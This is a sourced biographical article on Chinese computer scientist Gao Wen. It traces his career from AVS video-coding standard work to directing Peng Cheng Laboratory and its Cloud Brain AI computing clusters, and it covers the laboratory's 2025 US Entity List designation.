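# Gao Wen: career from video-coding research to director of Peng Cheng Laboratory

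## Education and posts before Peng Cheng Laboratory

Gao Wen (born 1956) is a Chinese computer scientist who has directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory for networks, computing and AI in Shenzhen, since 2018. He earlier led the group that wrote China's national video compression standard, and he held senior posts at several bodies that fund and organise Chinese computing research. He also helped draft the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the government's national AI strategy, according to City University of Macau's *Academician Gao Wen*.

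### Harbin, Tokyo and two American visits

Gao comes from Dalian, a port in north-eastern China. The most detailed official account of his career is the curriculum vitae in Peking University's *GAO Wen*, which begins with a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harbin University of Science and Technology in 1982. He then earned a master's degree (1985) and a doctorate (1988) in the same subject from Harbin Institute of Technology, a separate university. He received a second doctorate, in electrical engineering, from the University of Tokyo in 1991.

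That same year he became a professor of computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology, and he headed the department from 1993 to 1996. He was also a visiting scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1993 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Lab in 1994. His university does not give the length of the visits or describe his work there, so they are evidence of little more than early contact with two leading American groups.

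### The 863 programme

Gao took on his first national role while still in Harbin, joining the intelligent-computer project of the 863 programme as an expert in 1992. He became head of its expert panel in 1996. Harbin University of Science and Technology, his first university, reported both appointments in *Gao Wen, HUST Alumnus from Computer-79, Makes It to the CAE List* (2011).

The 863 programme was the Chinese state's main programme for catching up in advanced technology. Its name refers to March 1986, when four senior scientists proposed it to the leadership. Deng Xiaoping approved it personally, according to *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The state set the priority fields, including information technology, biotechnology and new materials, and relied on working scientists to run the research under what the ministry calls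 an "expert responsibility system". Expert committees supervised and advised on whole fields, while expert panels each made the technical decisions and managed the projects for a single subject. The ministry's description covers 2001 to 2005, but it presents the system as a continuation of existing practice, and intelligent computing was one of the programme's subjects. Gao's panel therefore probably had substantial influence over which technical approaches the state funded, although government officials also took part in the larger decisions.

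Intelligent computing was project 306 in the programme. *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology* (2004), an article in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, calls project 306 and Japan's fifth-generation computer project, an attempt to build machines for AI, the two important events for AI research in the late twentieth century.

The steering committee on intelligent computing oversaw the National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems, which opened in Beijing in March 1990. The centre also answered to the State Science and Technology Commission, then the government department for science. In the 1990s it had more than 60 employees under its director, Li Guojie. They worked on parallel computers, in which many processors share a task, and also on machine translation and the recognition of printed and handwritten Chinese. The centre's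 best-known product was Dawning 1, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) describes as China's first fully symmetric shared-memory multiprocessor, a computer whose processors all use one memory on equal terms. The centre set up a company in 1993 to sell the machine.

The Dawning 1 computer passed its official appraisal in 1993, three years before Gao became the panel's chairman, and nothing ties him to its design, so he should not get credit for it. Sources differ slightly on when he stepped down. Harbin University of Science and Technology has him leading the panel until 2000, whereas Peking University gives 1996 to 2001 for "Member and Chairman" together. Both could be right if he stayed on for a year as an ordinary member.

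### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

In 1996 Gao moved to Beijing as a professor at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT). That year the Chinese Academy of Sciences also selected him for its Hundred Talents Program, a scheme for promising younger researchers. ICT housed the intelligent-computing centre and gave it administrative support, so from 1996 Gao chaired the committee that supervised a centre inside his own institute.

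The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) employed Gao for a decade but never elected him as a member. In 2011 he was elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), which was not his employer. CAS is both an honorary society that elects distinguished scientists and a very large employer that runs research institutes, including ICT, though many countries keep these functions separate. CAE is a separate body for engineers and holds its own elections. In December 2013, CAS elected 53 new members and CAE elected 51, according to *科学共同体要闻* (2013) in Science & Technology Review.

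Members of both academies hold the title of academician for life. The title brings great prestige in China but no staff, budget or management duties. Those come with an office, such as the directorship of an institute, and end when the person leaves it. Chinese reports tend not to distinguish the title from the office. In *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*, a report on a speech by Gao, Sun and Zheng (2026) introduced him first as a CAE academician and then as director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, although only the directorship gives him managerial authority.

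Gao's first major post at CAS was managing director of ICT, in 1998 and 1999. The institute, founded in 1956, had contributed to the state's nuclear-weapon, missile and satellite programmes and went on to develop Loongson, a Chinese-designed general-purpose processor. His appointment coincided with an upheaval. In 1998 CAS launched its Knowledge Innovation Program, a reform that lasted until 2010 (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *National Knowledge Innovation Program*, 2022), and ICT joined the pilot stage at once. It is hard to tell how much of the change at ICT was Gao's doing. Hou (2003), in *做中国信息产业和高技术领域的“领头雁”*, credits the institute's new strategy to discussions under a later director, Li Guojie, who had run the intelligent-computing centre. But Hou worked in ICT's general office while Li was in charge, so the article was likely to focus on Li.

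From 2000 to 2004 Gao was executive vice-president of the CAS graduate school, and from 2000 to 2003 he was also a vice-president of the University of Science and Technology of China, also part of the academy. He was a professor at both, and he remained a professor at ICT and, until 2003, in Harbin. He therefore held posts at four institutions in three cities at once, and in 2002 he also took on the working group on the AVS video standard. He cannot have worked full-time in each post, and a list of his titles from this period overstates what he could have done in any one of them. He was also a member of the tenth National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's main political advisory body.

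### Peking University

Gao left ICT in 2006 for Peking University, where he has been a professor ever since, first in the School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science and later in the School of Computer Science. His posts there fall into two groups. Some were close to his own research. By 2011 he was director of the university's Institute of Digital Media, and Peking University's *Professor Gao Wen, Fellow of Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2020) lists him as head of digital video codec work at a national engineering laboratory. (A codec is the pair of programs that compress video and restore it for display.)

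His other posts were in university administration. Gao was director of the Faculty of Information and Engineering Sciences, a tier above the individual schools, from 2016 to 2019 and again from 2022 to 2024. From 2019 to 2021 he was dean of the School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science. By then he was already running the laboratory in Shenzhen, about 2,000 kilometres from the campus.

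Many biographies get the faculty post wrong, partly because of the university's own web pages. Peking University's *Gao, Wen*, an older profile on the site of its computer science school, still lists the directorship as current, along with two national posts that he gave up years ago. In May 2023, the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Gao Wen* (2023) called him dean of a "School of Information Science and Engineering". This is most likely a loose translation of his faculty title, since the date falls within his second term as head of the faculty. The curriculum vitae is a better guide because it dates each term, and it lists the last one as ending in 2024. He retains the university title of Boya Chair Professor, a named chair.

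Universities have also continued to list some of his earlier affiliations. Harbin Institute of Technology's *Professors* includes him, and in 2011 his first university described him as a professor both there and at ICT, years after those appointments ended, according to Peking University. Chinese universities often keep prominent former colleagues on their lists, so his name on a staff page is weak evidence that he still works there.

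### The National Natural Science Foundation of China

Gao was a vice-president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) from February 2013 until 2018. The NSFC, the state's principal funder of basic research, dates from 1986, as does the 863 programme, and Deng Xiaoping approved both. In *Wei Yang on the future of physics in China*, the NSFC's president told Durrani that the idea came from a group of scientists around the Nobel laureate Tsung-dao Lee, who suggested to Deng that China should have something similar to the United States' National Science Foundation. By the time of that interview, in 2016, the NSFC's budget had grown 300-fold. In 2017 it was 26.7 billion yuan, or 27% of China's spending on basic research, according to *Funding system reform for excellence in science* (2019), an interview with the next president.

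The NSFC works differently from the 863 programme. According to the World Economic Forum's *National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC)*, it awards grants through competitions in which other scientists review the proposals, across fields from the life sciences to management. Peer review limits what any single official can do for a favoured project. An agency's leaders have more influence over its rules and priorities. As a vice-president, Gao shared that influence with colleagues and worked under a president, at a body that funded more than a quarter of the country's basic research. What he did in the position is unclear. The two Peking University biographies that mention it give dates but not the departments he supervised or the changes he backed.

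In September 2026, eight years after he left the foundation, Gao gave a video address to a forum in Shanghai. Sun and Zheng reported that he called for research funding to combine fast grants, long-term support and prizes for solving set problems. He also wanted leading scientists and mission-driven teams to have much more freedom over their work and far less paperwork, and he criticised the habit of judging research by papers alone. The speech may reflect what he learned at the foundation, but it is not evidence of the policies he pursued there.

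### The China Computer Federation

Gao's last national post before Shenzhen was president of the China Computer Federation (CCF), China's professional society for computing, from February 2016 to 2020. The CCF dates from 1962 and takes no government funding. Its members elect its boards from more candidates than there are seats.

The federation's highest authority is a congress of member representatives, which amends the constitution, elects the board and reviews its work. In October 2019 more than 450 representatives and board candidates met in Suzhou and elected Mei Hong as the next president, according to the China Computer Federation's *CCF Elected a New President* (2019).

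Between congresses, the president has influence but cannot decide matters alone. The China Computer Federation's *中国计算机学会理事会条例* (2019), its council rules as revised near the end of Gao's term, gives the president and the secretary-general automatic seats on a nine-member executive committee. This committee studies important questions and drafts proposals, and a larger standing council then votes on them. The committee can settle a matter itself only with the standing council's authorisation. Under the federation's *中国计算机学会会士条例* (2015), its fellowship rules, the president also appoints the members of the committee that receives nominations for fellow, the society's highest academic honour for members. That committee forms the panel that selects the fellows.

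The office also gave Gao a public platform. Publicity for the federation's 2016 national congress listed him as president alongside Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi. By December 2019 the federation had 55,000 paid members and 36 technical committees, and its annual congress drew more than 7,000 people, according to the China Computer Federation (2019). It also ran a programming olympiad with 110,000 school-age entrants a year and published a list of recommended conferences and journals. Without matching figures from early 2016, these numbers don't show how much the federation grew under him.

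From 2016 until 2018, Gao was president of the federation, a vice-president of the NSFC and director of a faculty at Peking University. He left the NSFC in 2018, the year he became founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and remained president of the federation for two more years.

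## Video coding, the AVS standard and the honours that followed

Gao led the working group on China's Audio Video coding Standard (AVS) from its start in 2002, alongside his administrative posts. The Greater Bay Area Science Forum still listed him as the group's leader in May 2023.

### How video coding works

An encoder divides each frame of a video into blocks and predicts each block from pixels the decoder will already have. It can use neighbouring pixels in the same frame, which works well for a clear sky or a plain wall. It can also use a similar patch in an earlier frame, along with a motion vector, a pair of numbers that gives how far the patch has moved. The encoder then subtracts the prediction from the real block, and if the prediction was good, the remainder is mostly close to zero.

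Next, a mathematical transform expresses the remainder as a mixture of patterns, from flat to finely rippled. A few coarse patterns usually account for most of it. The encoder divides each pattern's strength by a chosen step size and rounds the result, so many of the faint, fine patterns become zero. This rounding, called quantisation, permanently loses information. A larger step saves more data but gives a poorer picture. Finally, the encoder gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. The decoder reverses these steps and adds the remainder to the same prediction.

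Ma, Huang and colleagues (2015), in a magazine article Gao co-wrote, call this the traditional framework, and AVS follows it. The second AVS generation, for example, allows blocks of up to 64 × 64 pixels and has 33 ways of predicting a block's brightness from its neighbours.

Video coding greatly reduces the data needed for 8K video. An 8K frame has 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, or about 33.2 million. In a common broadcast format, each pixel takes 15 bits on average: 10 for brightness and 5 for colour, which neighbouring pixels share. At 60 frames a second, uncompressed 8K video in this format needs about 29.9 gigabits a second (33.2 million × 15 × 60). The Japanese broadcaster NHK sent 8K video in the same format by satellite at 100 megabits a second, according to Display Daily's report from a 2019 trade show. That is about one three-hundredth of the uncompressed rate.

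NHK used an international standard, HEVC. China's CCTV-8K channel uses AVS3, the third generation of AVS, at 120 megabits a second, according to Jiang and Lin's *Application Practice of 8K Ultra-High-Definition Television at the Beijing Winter Olympics* (2022). China broadcasts 50 frames a second, so at 15 bits a pixel the uncompressed video would take 24.9 gigabits a second, and the compression ratio would be about 207 to 1. 8K Association's *IP 8K Signal Routing from the Beijing 2022 Winter Olympics* (2022) gives a range of 80 to 120 megabits a second. At 80 megabits, the ratio would be about 311 to 1. These ratios do not show which standard is better, because each broadcaster chose its own picture quality.

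### Patent fees and the working group

A video standard lets one company's television decode another company's broadcast, but every manufacturer needs a licence for the patented techniques it uses. Chinese makers of DVD players learned this around 2000, when customs officers at a European port impounded a shipload of them over unpaid fees. IEEE Spectrum's *Why China Wants Its Own Digital Video Standard* put the fees at about $9 a player, nearly half the cost of making one. In *AVS*, a slide presentation in Geneva, Gao (2005) put them at about $20 on top of a $30 device. Gao was promoting an alternative and had a reason to choose a high figure, but even $9 was a heavy burden on such a cheap product.

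Gao accepted that the charges were legal. His remedy was a standard whose contributors would agree on patent terms while writing it and make their money from products instead of patents. The Ministry of Information Industry's science and technology department set up the working group in June 2002, according to Gao's abstract for the same talk. Ma and colleagues date the group to March, which may refer to a conference on broadband and streaming media in Beijing that month. Gao's slides list the conference as the first milestone.

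Companies that joined the group had to choose a default licence for their patents: free of charge, through a shared pool, or on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which leave the price open. Companies that contributed technology also had to disclose their relevant patents, and for patents in China they could choose only free licensing or the pool. If an outsider owned a technique and would not cooperate, the group would remove it from the standard. The licence for the Chinese market was to cost one yuan, then about 12 US cents, and to cover video, audio, transmission and copy protection.

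Although AVS was a national project, experts from eight foreign companies, including Microsoft, Nokia and Sony, helped draw up its patent rules, which the members accepted in September 2004. By May 2005 the group had 133 members. Design & Reuse's *Chinese audio video codec rises*, a trade report from the period, called the process largely transparent and predicted that the standard would save at least tens of millions of dollars in fees.

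Gao's slides also show how the group made technical decisions. In July 2003 it accepted a transform designed at Zhejiang University. Four weeks later it switched to one from Gao's own institute, ICT, because it needed less computation. At the end of August it returned to a Zhejiang design that gave better pictures, and it made a final choice in November after engineers had checked the rival proposals overnight. Gao presumably picked this example to show that the group was open, but it still suggests that the group could overrule his institute and that AVS was the work of many engineers under his leadership rather than his personal invention.

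### Three generations and the IEEE standards

*Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares the AVS generations with the successive international standards H.264, HEVC and VVC.

| Generation | Main uses | Completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS1 | Standard- and high-definition television | 2003; national standard in 2006 | Competitive with H.264, with simpler processing |
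| AVS2 | Ultra-high-definition television, surveillance, videoconferencing | 2016 | About 30% less data than AVS1; comparable to HEVC |
| AVS3 | 8K television and video with a wider range of brightness | Main version 2019; high version 2021 | About 23.5% (main) to 34% (high) less data than AVS2; on a par with VVC |

AVS1 was meant to be cheap to build into equipment. According to Gao's slides, it predicted each block from at most two earlier or later frames, whereas H.264 allowed up to 16. AVS2 did not match HEVC until three years after HEVC came out, so foreign companies had little technical reason to switch. But the main version of AVS3 came a year before VVC.

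The group is now working on a codec made of neural networks. The project began in 2023 with a version that needed about three times as much data as AVS3 for the same measured brightness quality. Sheng and colleagues report that by January 2026 the codec needed about 4% less data than AVS3 in tests of the low-delay coding used for live communication. The group also capped computation per pixel, because an earlier network that had beaten AVS3 needed far too much computation for ordinary devices.

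AVS work entered international standards through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes technical standards. In 2012 the IEEE set up its 1857 working group with AVS members who also belonged to its standards association. IEEE membership lists name Gao as chair. The group published standards for video, audio and systems in 2013, and AVS2 became project 1857.4. This gave AVS technology recognition outside China's national system. But largely the same people wrote both sets of standards under the same leader, so the IEEE label is weak evidence that outside experts preferred AVS to its rivals.

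### Use in China and abroad

Chinese television uses all three generations of AVS. CCTV-16, the Olympic channel launched in October 2021, uses AVS2 for its 4K version and AVS+, a 2012 extension of AVS1, for its high-definition version, according to the AVS Workgroup's *Chronicles*. Jiang and Lin report that CCTV-8K reached cable customers in Beijing and Guangdong, and more than 120 large public screens, in time for the 2022 Winter Olympics. Later that year China Mobile's streaming service, Migu, used AVS3 to show the football World Cup on phones.

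These deployments are national in scale, but much of the television use is due to official decisions. In January 2021 the state broadcaster, China Media Group, issued technical rules that required AVS3 for 8K programmes. Internet companies have more freedom, and at least some back more than one standard. Tencent has also backed HEVC and sits on the governing board of AOMedia, a rival alliance that includes Google and Netflix, according to The Broadcast Bridge's *Chinese Codecs Tipped For Success In Latest Russian Competition*.

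Critics have long said that AVS was little used outside China. Streaming Media's *The China Problem*, published in late 2016, found that it had been less widely adopted abroad than other royalty-free formats. One reason was that the group worked in Chinese and translated its documents later. Chinese companies also owned almost 90% of the patent pool. Breznitz and Murphree (2013), in *Technology Standards in China*, do not discuss AVS by name, but they were harsher about China's home-grown standards in general. They wrote that none had won significant support abroad and that most had limited success even in China.

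Breznitz and Murphree also offer the best argument for AVS. They argue that a cheap Chinese alternative pushed the owners of foreign standards to lower their royalties, including in "digital media encoding". If so, AVS could have helped Chinese manufacturers even when they used a foreign standard. Breznitz and Murphree give no figures for video coding, so the size of any saving is unknown.

The group's supporters point instead to DVB, an industry consortium whose specifications guide digital television in many countries. In July 2022 DVB added AVS3 to its core specification, the first time it had accepted a codec from the Chinese group (Digital TV News' *DVB adds AVS3 codec to core specification* (2022)). Peng Cheng Laboratory called this a milestone in taking Chinese standards abroad, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国音视频编解码标准纳入国际标准* (2022).

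The decision did more to address the complaint about recognition than the one about use, because DVB offers broadcasters a choice of codecs and had added VVC, with matching picture formats, earlier the same year. The laboratory had organised tests in support of AVS3. DVB first reported that the results submitted to it showed savings of about 40% over HEVC, but later said only that they exceeded 30%. When DVB also added the AVS3 audio codec, it said this could extend DVB's reach "especially in Chinese markets". Gao's 2005 plan was to deploy AVS in China first and then worldwide. AVS has largely been deployed in Chinese television, but there is little sign yet of worldwide deployment.

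### Faces, sign language and surveillance video

Outside television, Gao won second-class national prizes for a system that recognised and synthesised Chinese sign language (2003) and for a face-recognition system (2005), according to Peking University. His work on surveillance video was more closely related to AVS. A fixed camera records almost the same background for hours, so the encoder can build one clean background picture and predict later frames from it. AVS1 gained surveillance versions in 2008 and 2011, and AVS2 developed this technique further. Ma and colleagues explain that the background picture also helps software detect and track moving objects, and that AVS2 can store location and movement data to follow an object from one camera to another.

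### The honours

The IEEE made Gao a fellow in 2009 for "contributions to object-based video representation and scalable video coding technologies and standards". Object-based methods treat the things in a scene separately instead of coding only rectangular frames. Scalable coding produces a single stream that different devices can decode at different qualities. The citation refers to standards but does not mention AVS.

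The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected Gao an academician in 2011. His university gives no citation for the election, so it is unclear whether AVS alone earned him the title. AVS was certainly prominent in his record by then, and in 2010 he had received the China Computer Federation's Wang Xuan Award for audio and video coding.

In 2013 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based international computing society, named him a fellow "for contributions to video technology, and for leadership to advance computing in China". Unlike the IEEE, the ACM explicitly honoured his work as an organiser.

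Gao's highest national prize is the first-class National Technology Invention Award for 2020, which he and his project team received in November 2021. It recognised their technology for coding and decoding ultra-high-definition video. The AVS Workgroup credits the project with leading the development of AVS2, producing encoder and decoder chips, and supporting CCTV-4K, China's first ultra-high-definition channel.

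Gao's award was the top class within the invention category, which ranks below the State Preeminent Science and Technology Award, China's top science award. Some accounts confuse the two. The Preeminent Award is a separate prize for individuals, with no more than two winners a year. For 2020 it went to the aircraft designer Gu Songfen and the nuclear scientist Wang Dazhong.

Sources also disagree on his other national prizes. The Greater Bay Area Science Forum credits him with three invention awards and five for scientific and technological progress, while Peking University lists two and six. Both add up to eight, so one of them has probably put a prize in the wrong category. The university also lists a second-class Natural Science Award from 2015 for research on computer vision.

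## Directing Peng Cheng Laboratory since 2018

Like AVS, Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCL) depends on state backing and on Chinese companies, above all Huawei. Gao was still its director on 13 September 2026, when Sun and Zheng reported on his speech to the Shanghai forum.

### Founding, status and size

In December 2017 Guangdong province launched its first four provincial laboratories, including one in Shenzhen for cyberspace science and technology. Its main host was the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, according to Guangzhou Daily (2017), and its partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Shenzhen's supercomputing centre, Huawei and Tencent. This was almost certainly PCL under an earlier name, since a US export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), lists "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science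 and Technology" as one of PCL's aliases. Gao had studied and taught at Harbin Institute of Technology and was a professor at one of the partner universities, which may have helped his appointment.

The province led the scheme, but city governments organised the laboratories, and the governor told them to secure the construction money. Shenzhen therefore probably paid much of the early cost. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, says the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded PCL in 2018. Both dates can be right if work started with the December ceremony and the institution followed a few months later.

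PCL's legal status is less clear. Guangdong meant its provincial laboratories to be a "reserve team" for future national ones. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), a notice for doctoral applicants, describes PCL as a base for the country's strategic scientific strength in networks and information. A recruitment notice for its 2022 doctoral programme describes it as an institution whose founding the central authorities had approved, and MERICS discusses it as part of China's national laboratory system. These descriptions point to a national role, but none gives a date on which PCL formally became a national laboratory, so it is safest to call it a provincially founded laboratory that has taken on national work.

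According to the 2022 programme's notice, PCL has 31 academicians. Some may, like Gao, also hold posts elsewhere, so the number is a poor guide to the size of the full-time staff. MERICS counts around 410 PCL scientists in fields that China designates as frontier or strategic, but they too are only part of the workforce. PCL's research covers mobile, optical, deep-space and underwater communications, as well as high-performance computing and Cloud Brain, its series of AI computing clusters.

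PCL also trains doctoral students in partnership with universities. Under the 2021 scheme, 30 students were to take courses at Southern University of Science and Technology, which would award their degrees, and do their thesis research on national projects at PCL. By 2022 seven universities were taking part, with at least five more planned for 2023.

Gao's formal powers as director are unclear, including his control over the budget and senior appointments. He has publicly represented PCL in dealings with other institutions and announced its largest project. In April 2022, for example, he spoke at the signing of an agreement to set up a joint School of Future Technology, according to South China University of Technology's *A Win-win Integration of Science and Education* (2022).

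### Cloud Brain I, II and III

Each Cloud Brain is a large group of AI chips connected so that they can share a job. PCL developed the first in 2019 with chips from the American company Nvidia, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. It turned to Huawei for the next two.

Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCL) announced the first phase of Cloud Brain II in November 2019. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* put Cloud Brain's speed at 100 petaflops, or 10^17 operations a second, with a plan to reach 1,000 petaflops (one exaFLOPS) the next year. In September 2020 the machine moved to a site of about 3,000 square metres in Shenzhen's Nanshan District. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) called it the world's largest AI computing platform, although 1,000 petaflops was still a goal.

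Better evidence of its working capacity came in 2021, when PCL and Huawei trained a language model, PanGu-α, on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Huawei rated each chip at 0.256 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, so together they had a theoretical peak of about 524 petaflops. If the planned capacity was also for 16-bit arithmetic, at least half of it was available by then.

The number of bits matters because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperCluster, a much larger system that the company unveiled in September 2025, is an example. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its promised speed as 524 exaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and about 1,000 with 4-bit numbers on the same hardware.

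Gao announced the plan for Cloud Brain III at a forum at Peking University in November 2023. The machine was to use Huawei's Ascend 910C chip and reach up to 16 exaFLOPS, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). That is 16 times the target for Cloud Brain II. PCL expected to unveil Cloud Brain III in late 2024 or early 2025.

Reports of the plan do not specify the numerical precision for the 16 exaFLOPS figure. By June 2026, Huawei had tested Cloud Brain III's storage with 664 compute nodes, the separate computers that make up a cluster, so at least part of the machine was running. The node count does not show how many AI chips the nodes contained, so the test does not prove that the machine had reached its target speed.

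PCL expected Cloud Brain III to be "probably" the largest AI computing platform in the world, but Huawei's later plans make it unlikely to remain so. Even if Gao's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and halving the Atlas 950's 8-bit speed gives a fair comparison, the Atlas system would be about 16 times as fast. Like Cloud Brain III's speed, the Atlas 950's was a promised figure when Huawei announced it.

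The target can still give an idea of what Cloud Brain III could do. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that US lawmakers have used to identify the most advanced models. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that the machine achieves 40% of its peak speed:

- Useful speed: 16 × 10^18 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second
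- Time needed: 10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) = about 15.6 million seconds, or 181 days

This assumes that the machine reaches its full target, that the target is for a precision suitable for training, and that one job occupies every chip for six months without a break. At 30% utilisation, the run would take 241 days. If the 16 exaFLOPS were an 8-bit figure and the training needed 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, the run would take about a year even at 40% utilisation. Cloud Brain II, at one exaFLOPS and 40% utilisation, would need almost eight years. Cloud Brain III would let PCL complete a run of this size, but only if the laboratory gave up most other uses of the machine for months.

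### Storage and computing rankings

In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place on the IO500, a ranking of storage systems that does not measure how fast a cluster's chips calculate. Storage matters in AI because a cluster has to read huge training datasets and regularly save copies of a partly trained model in case a chip fails.

Huawei (2026), which supplied the storage, reported a score of 603,334.58, or 2.8 times the previous record. The system moved 8,291 gibibytes (about 8.9 terabytes) of data a second and handled about 43.9 billion metadata operations a second, such as creating a file or looking one up. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates, in the benchmark's own units, so a system cannot do well on bandwidth alone.

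Cloud Brain II had led the same ranking in November 2020, with a score of 7,043.99. According to Shenzhen Government Online (2020), it was the first Chinese system to do so. Cloud Brain III's score is about 86 times as high, but this doesn't mean that it trains models 86 times as fast.

Cloud Brain III came first on the IO500's full list and on its research list, which covers tests of what a storage system can do at its limit. A product from Sugon, another Chinese company, led the production lists, which are for systems in regular service, according to StorageNewsletter's *ISC 2026* (2026). Cloud Brain III's ranking strongly suggests that its storage was very fast, but it is weaker evidence that researchers were already using the whole machine every day.

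In the same month, a different Shenzhen machine, Lingsheng (LineShine in English), took first place on the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers by calculating speed. Lingsheng is not one of Gao's machines. It belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which designed and built it with partners, as Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) explains. The centre was, however, a partner in the provincial laboratory of 2017, and People's Daily Online's *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026) presented the two machines as the "super twin brains" of the city's Guangming Science City.

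Lingsheng reached 2.198 exaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and it kept first place in November. This speed is not directly comparable with Cloud Brain III's 16 exaFLOPS, which is a target rather than a measurement. The TOP500 test also solves a very large system of equations with 64-bit numbers, which take far more work than the shorter numbers common in AI. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought that Lingsheng's rank might reveal more about China's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI.

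### Language models and the computing network

Gao justified Cloud Brain by arguing that universities and companies needed shared resources to build large models. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020), a slide presentation for the United Nations' AI for Good programme, he said PCL should provide other AI researchers with computing power, data and models. The data had to be plentiful but protected, and the models had to be open source so that others could build on them.

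PanGu-α was the first big product of this approach. Its largest version had 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the developers prepared about 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text for it. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the parameters alone take up 400 gigabytes, while an Ascend 910 chip had 32 gigabytes of memory. The developers therefore had to divide the model among many chips, and they also fed different batches of text to different groups of chips. Huawei's MindSpore software automated much of this division. For Huawei, the project tested whether its chips and software could replace Nvidia's in large-scale training.

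The published results are less impressive than the parameter count, because the main comparisons used smaller versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 2.6-billion version beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on most of the language tasks. This showed that the method worked, but not how the 200-billion version compared with the best foreign models.

Cloud Brain also helped Baidu, the Chinese search company, train large language models, according to MERICS. PCL later developed its own series, Pengcheng Mind. The largest version, from 2023, had 200 billion parameters, the same number as PanGu-α.

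Neither model is close to the frontier in 2026. PanGu-α was built to continue text, whereas today's leading models can carry out long programming and research tasks with little help. MERICS reports that PCL's computers now also run models from other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's R1, on Chinese chips. PCL's computing power and its early work with Huawei's chips may therefore have contributed more to Chinese AI than the models that carry its name.

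PCL also leads work on the China Computing Network, which connects Cloud Brain to AI computing centres in other cities. A researcher can submit a job in one place, and the network's software sends it to a centre with suitable chips and spare capacity. This is useful when one centre is full and another is idle. The network is much less suited to training a single very large model, because the chips must exchange results at every step and long-distance links are far slower than the connections inside a cluster. The centres' combined speed therefore overstates the computing power any one project can use.

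### US export controls and reported military links

On 6 January 2025 the US government added PCL to its Entity List, which names organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to supply PCL with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. A committee from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

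The Bureau of Industry and Security gave one set of reasons for listing PCL and six other Chinese organisations. It accused them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization". It also linked them to "activities of concern", including work on hypersonic weapons, software for modelling weapons damage, and other support for military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

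Because the bureau describes the seven entities jointly, readers can't tell which of these activities it attributes to PCL. Four of the other six are institutes or companies for optics or optoelectronics, and any of the seven may have done the hypersonic work. The bureau is more specific elsewhere in the rule, for example naming one company as a supplier of precision-guided missiles to the Chinese military. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The rule shows that the US government regards PCL as a military risk, but it gives outsiders little way to check the claim.

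According to MERICS, PCL has one of China's most advanced cyber ranges, a simulated computer network in which people can practise attack and defence. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet censorship system, was behind the range's creation and has called for the use of AI to make cyberattacks more effective. MERICS writes that the Chinese military "is believed" to practise offensive operations there, but does not say who believes this or on what evidence.

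The institute also raises concerns about Gao's research on smart cities, because China has used such systems for mass surveillance. It says he aims to use less computing power, organise data better and handle tasks not defined in advance. These aims could serve traffic management as well as policing, so they don't show that he intended either.

The listing probably did little to disrupt Cloud Brain's supply of AI chips, since PCL had turned to Huawei more than five years earlier. It could do more harm to PCL's use of other American equipment and software, and to its foreign partnerships. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that PCL researchers wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

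### The 2025 IEEE award

A few months before the listing, the IEEE chose Gao for its 2025 Innovation in Societal Infrastructure Award. The prize is for information technology that serves society, especially systems that spread work over many computers. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *SPS Members Receive 2025 IEEE Technical Field Award* (2024) gives the citation, which is for "contributions to and leadership in" efficient video encoding and high-performance computing infrastructure for AI.

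The IEEE had made Gao a fellow in 2009 for video work alone. This time its citation listed AI computing first. That almost certainly refers to Cloud Brain, although the citation mentions neither the machines nor PCL. The word "leadership" fits what is known of his role in the project, since Huawei supplied the chips and many engineers did the technical work.

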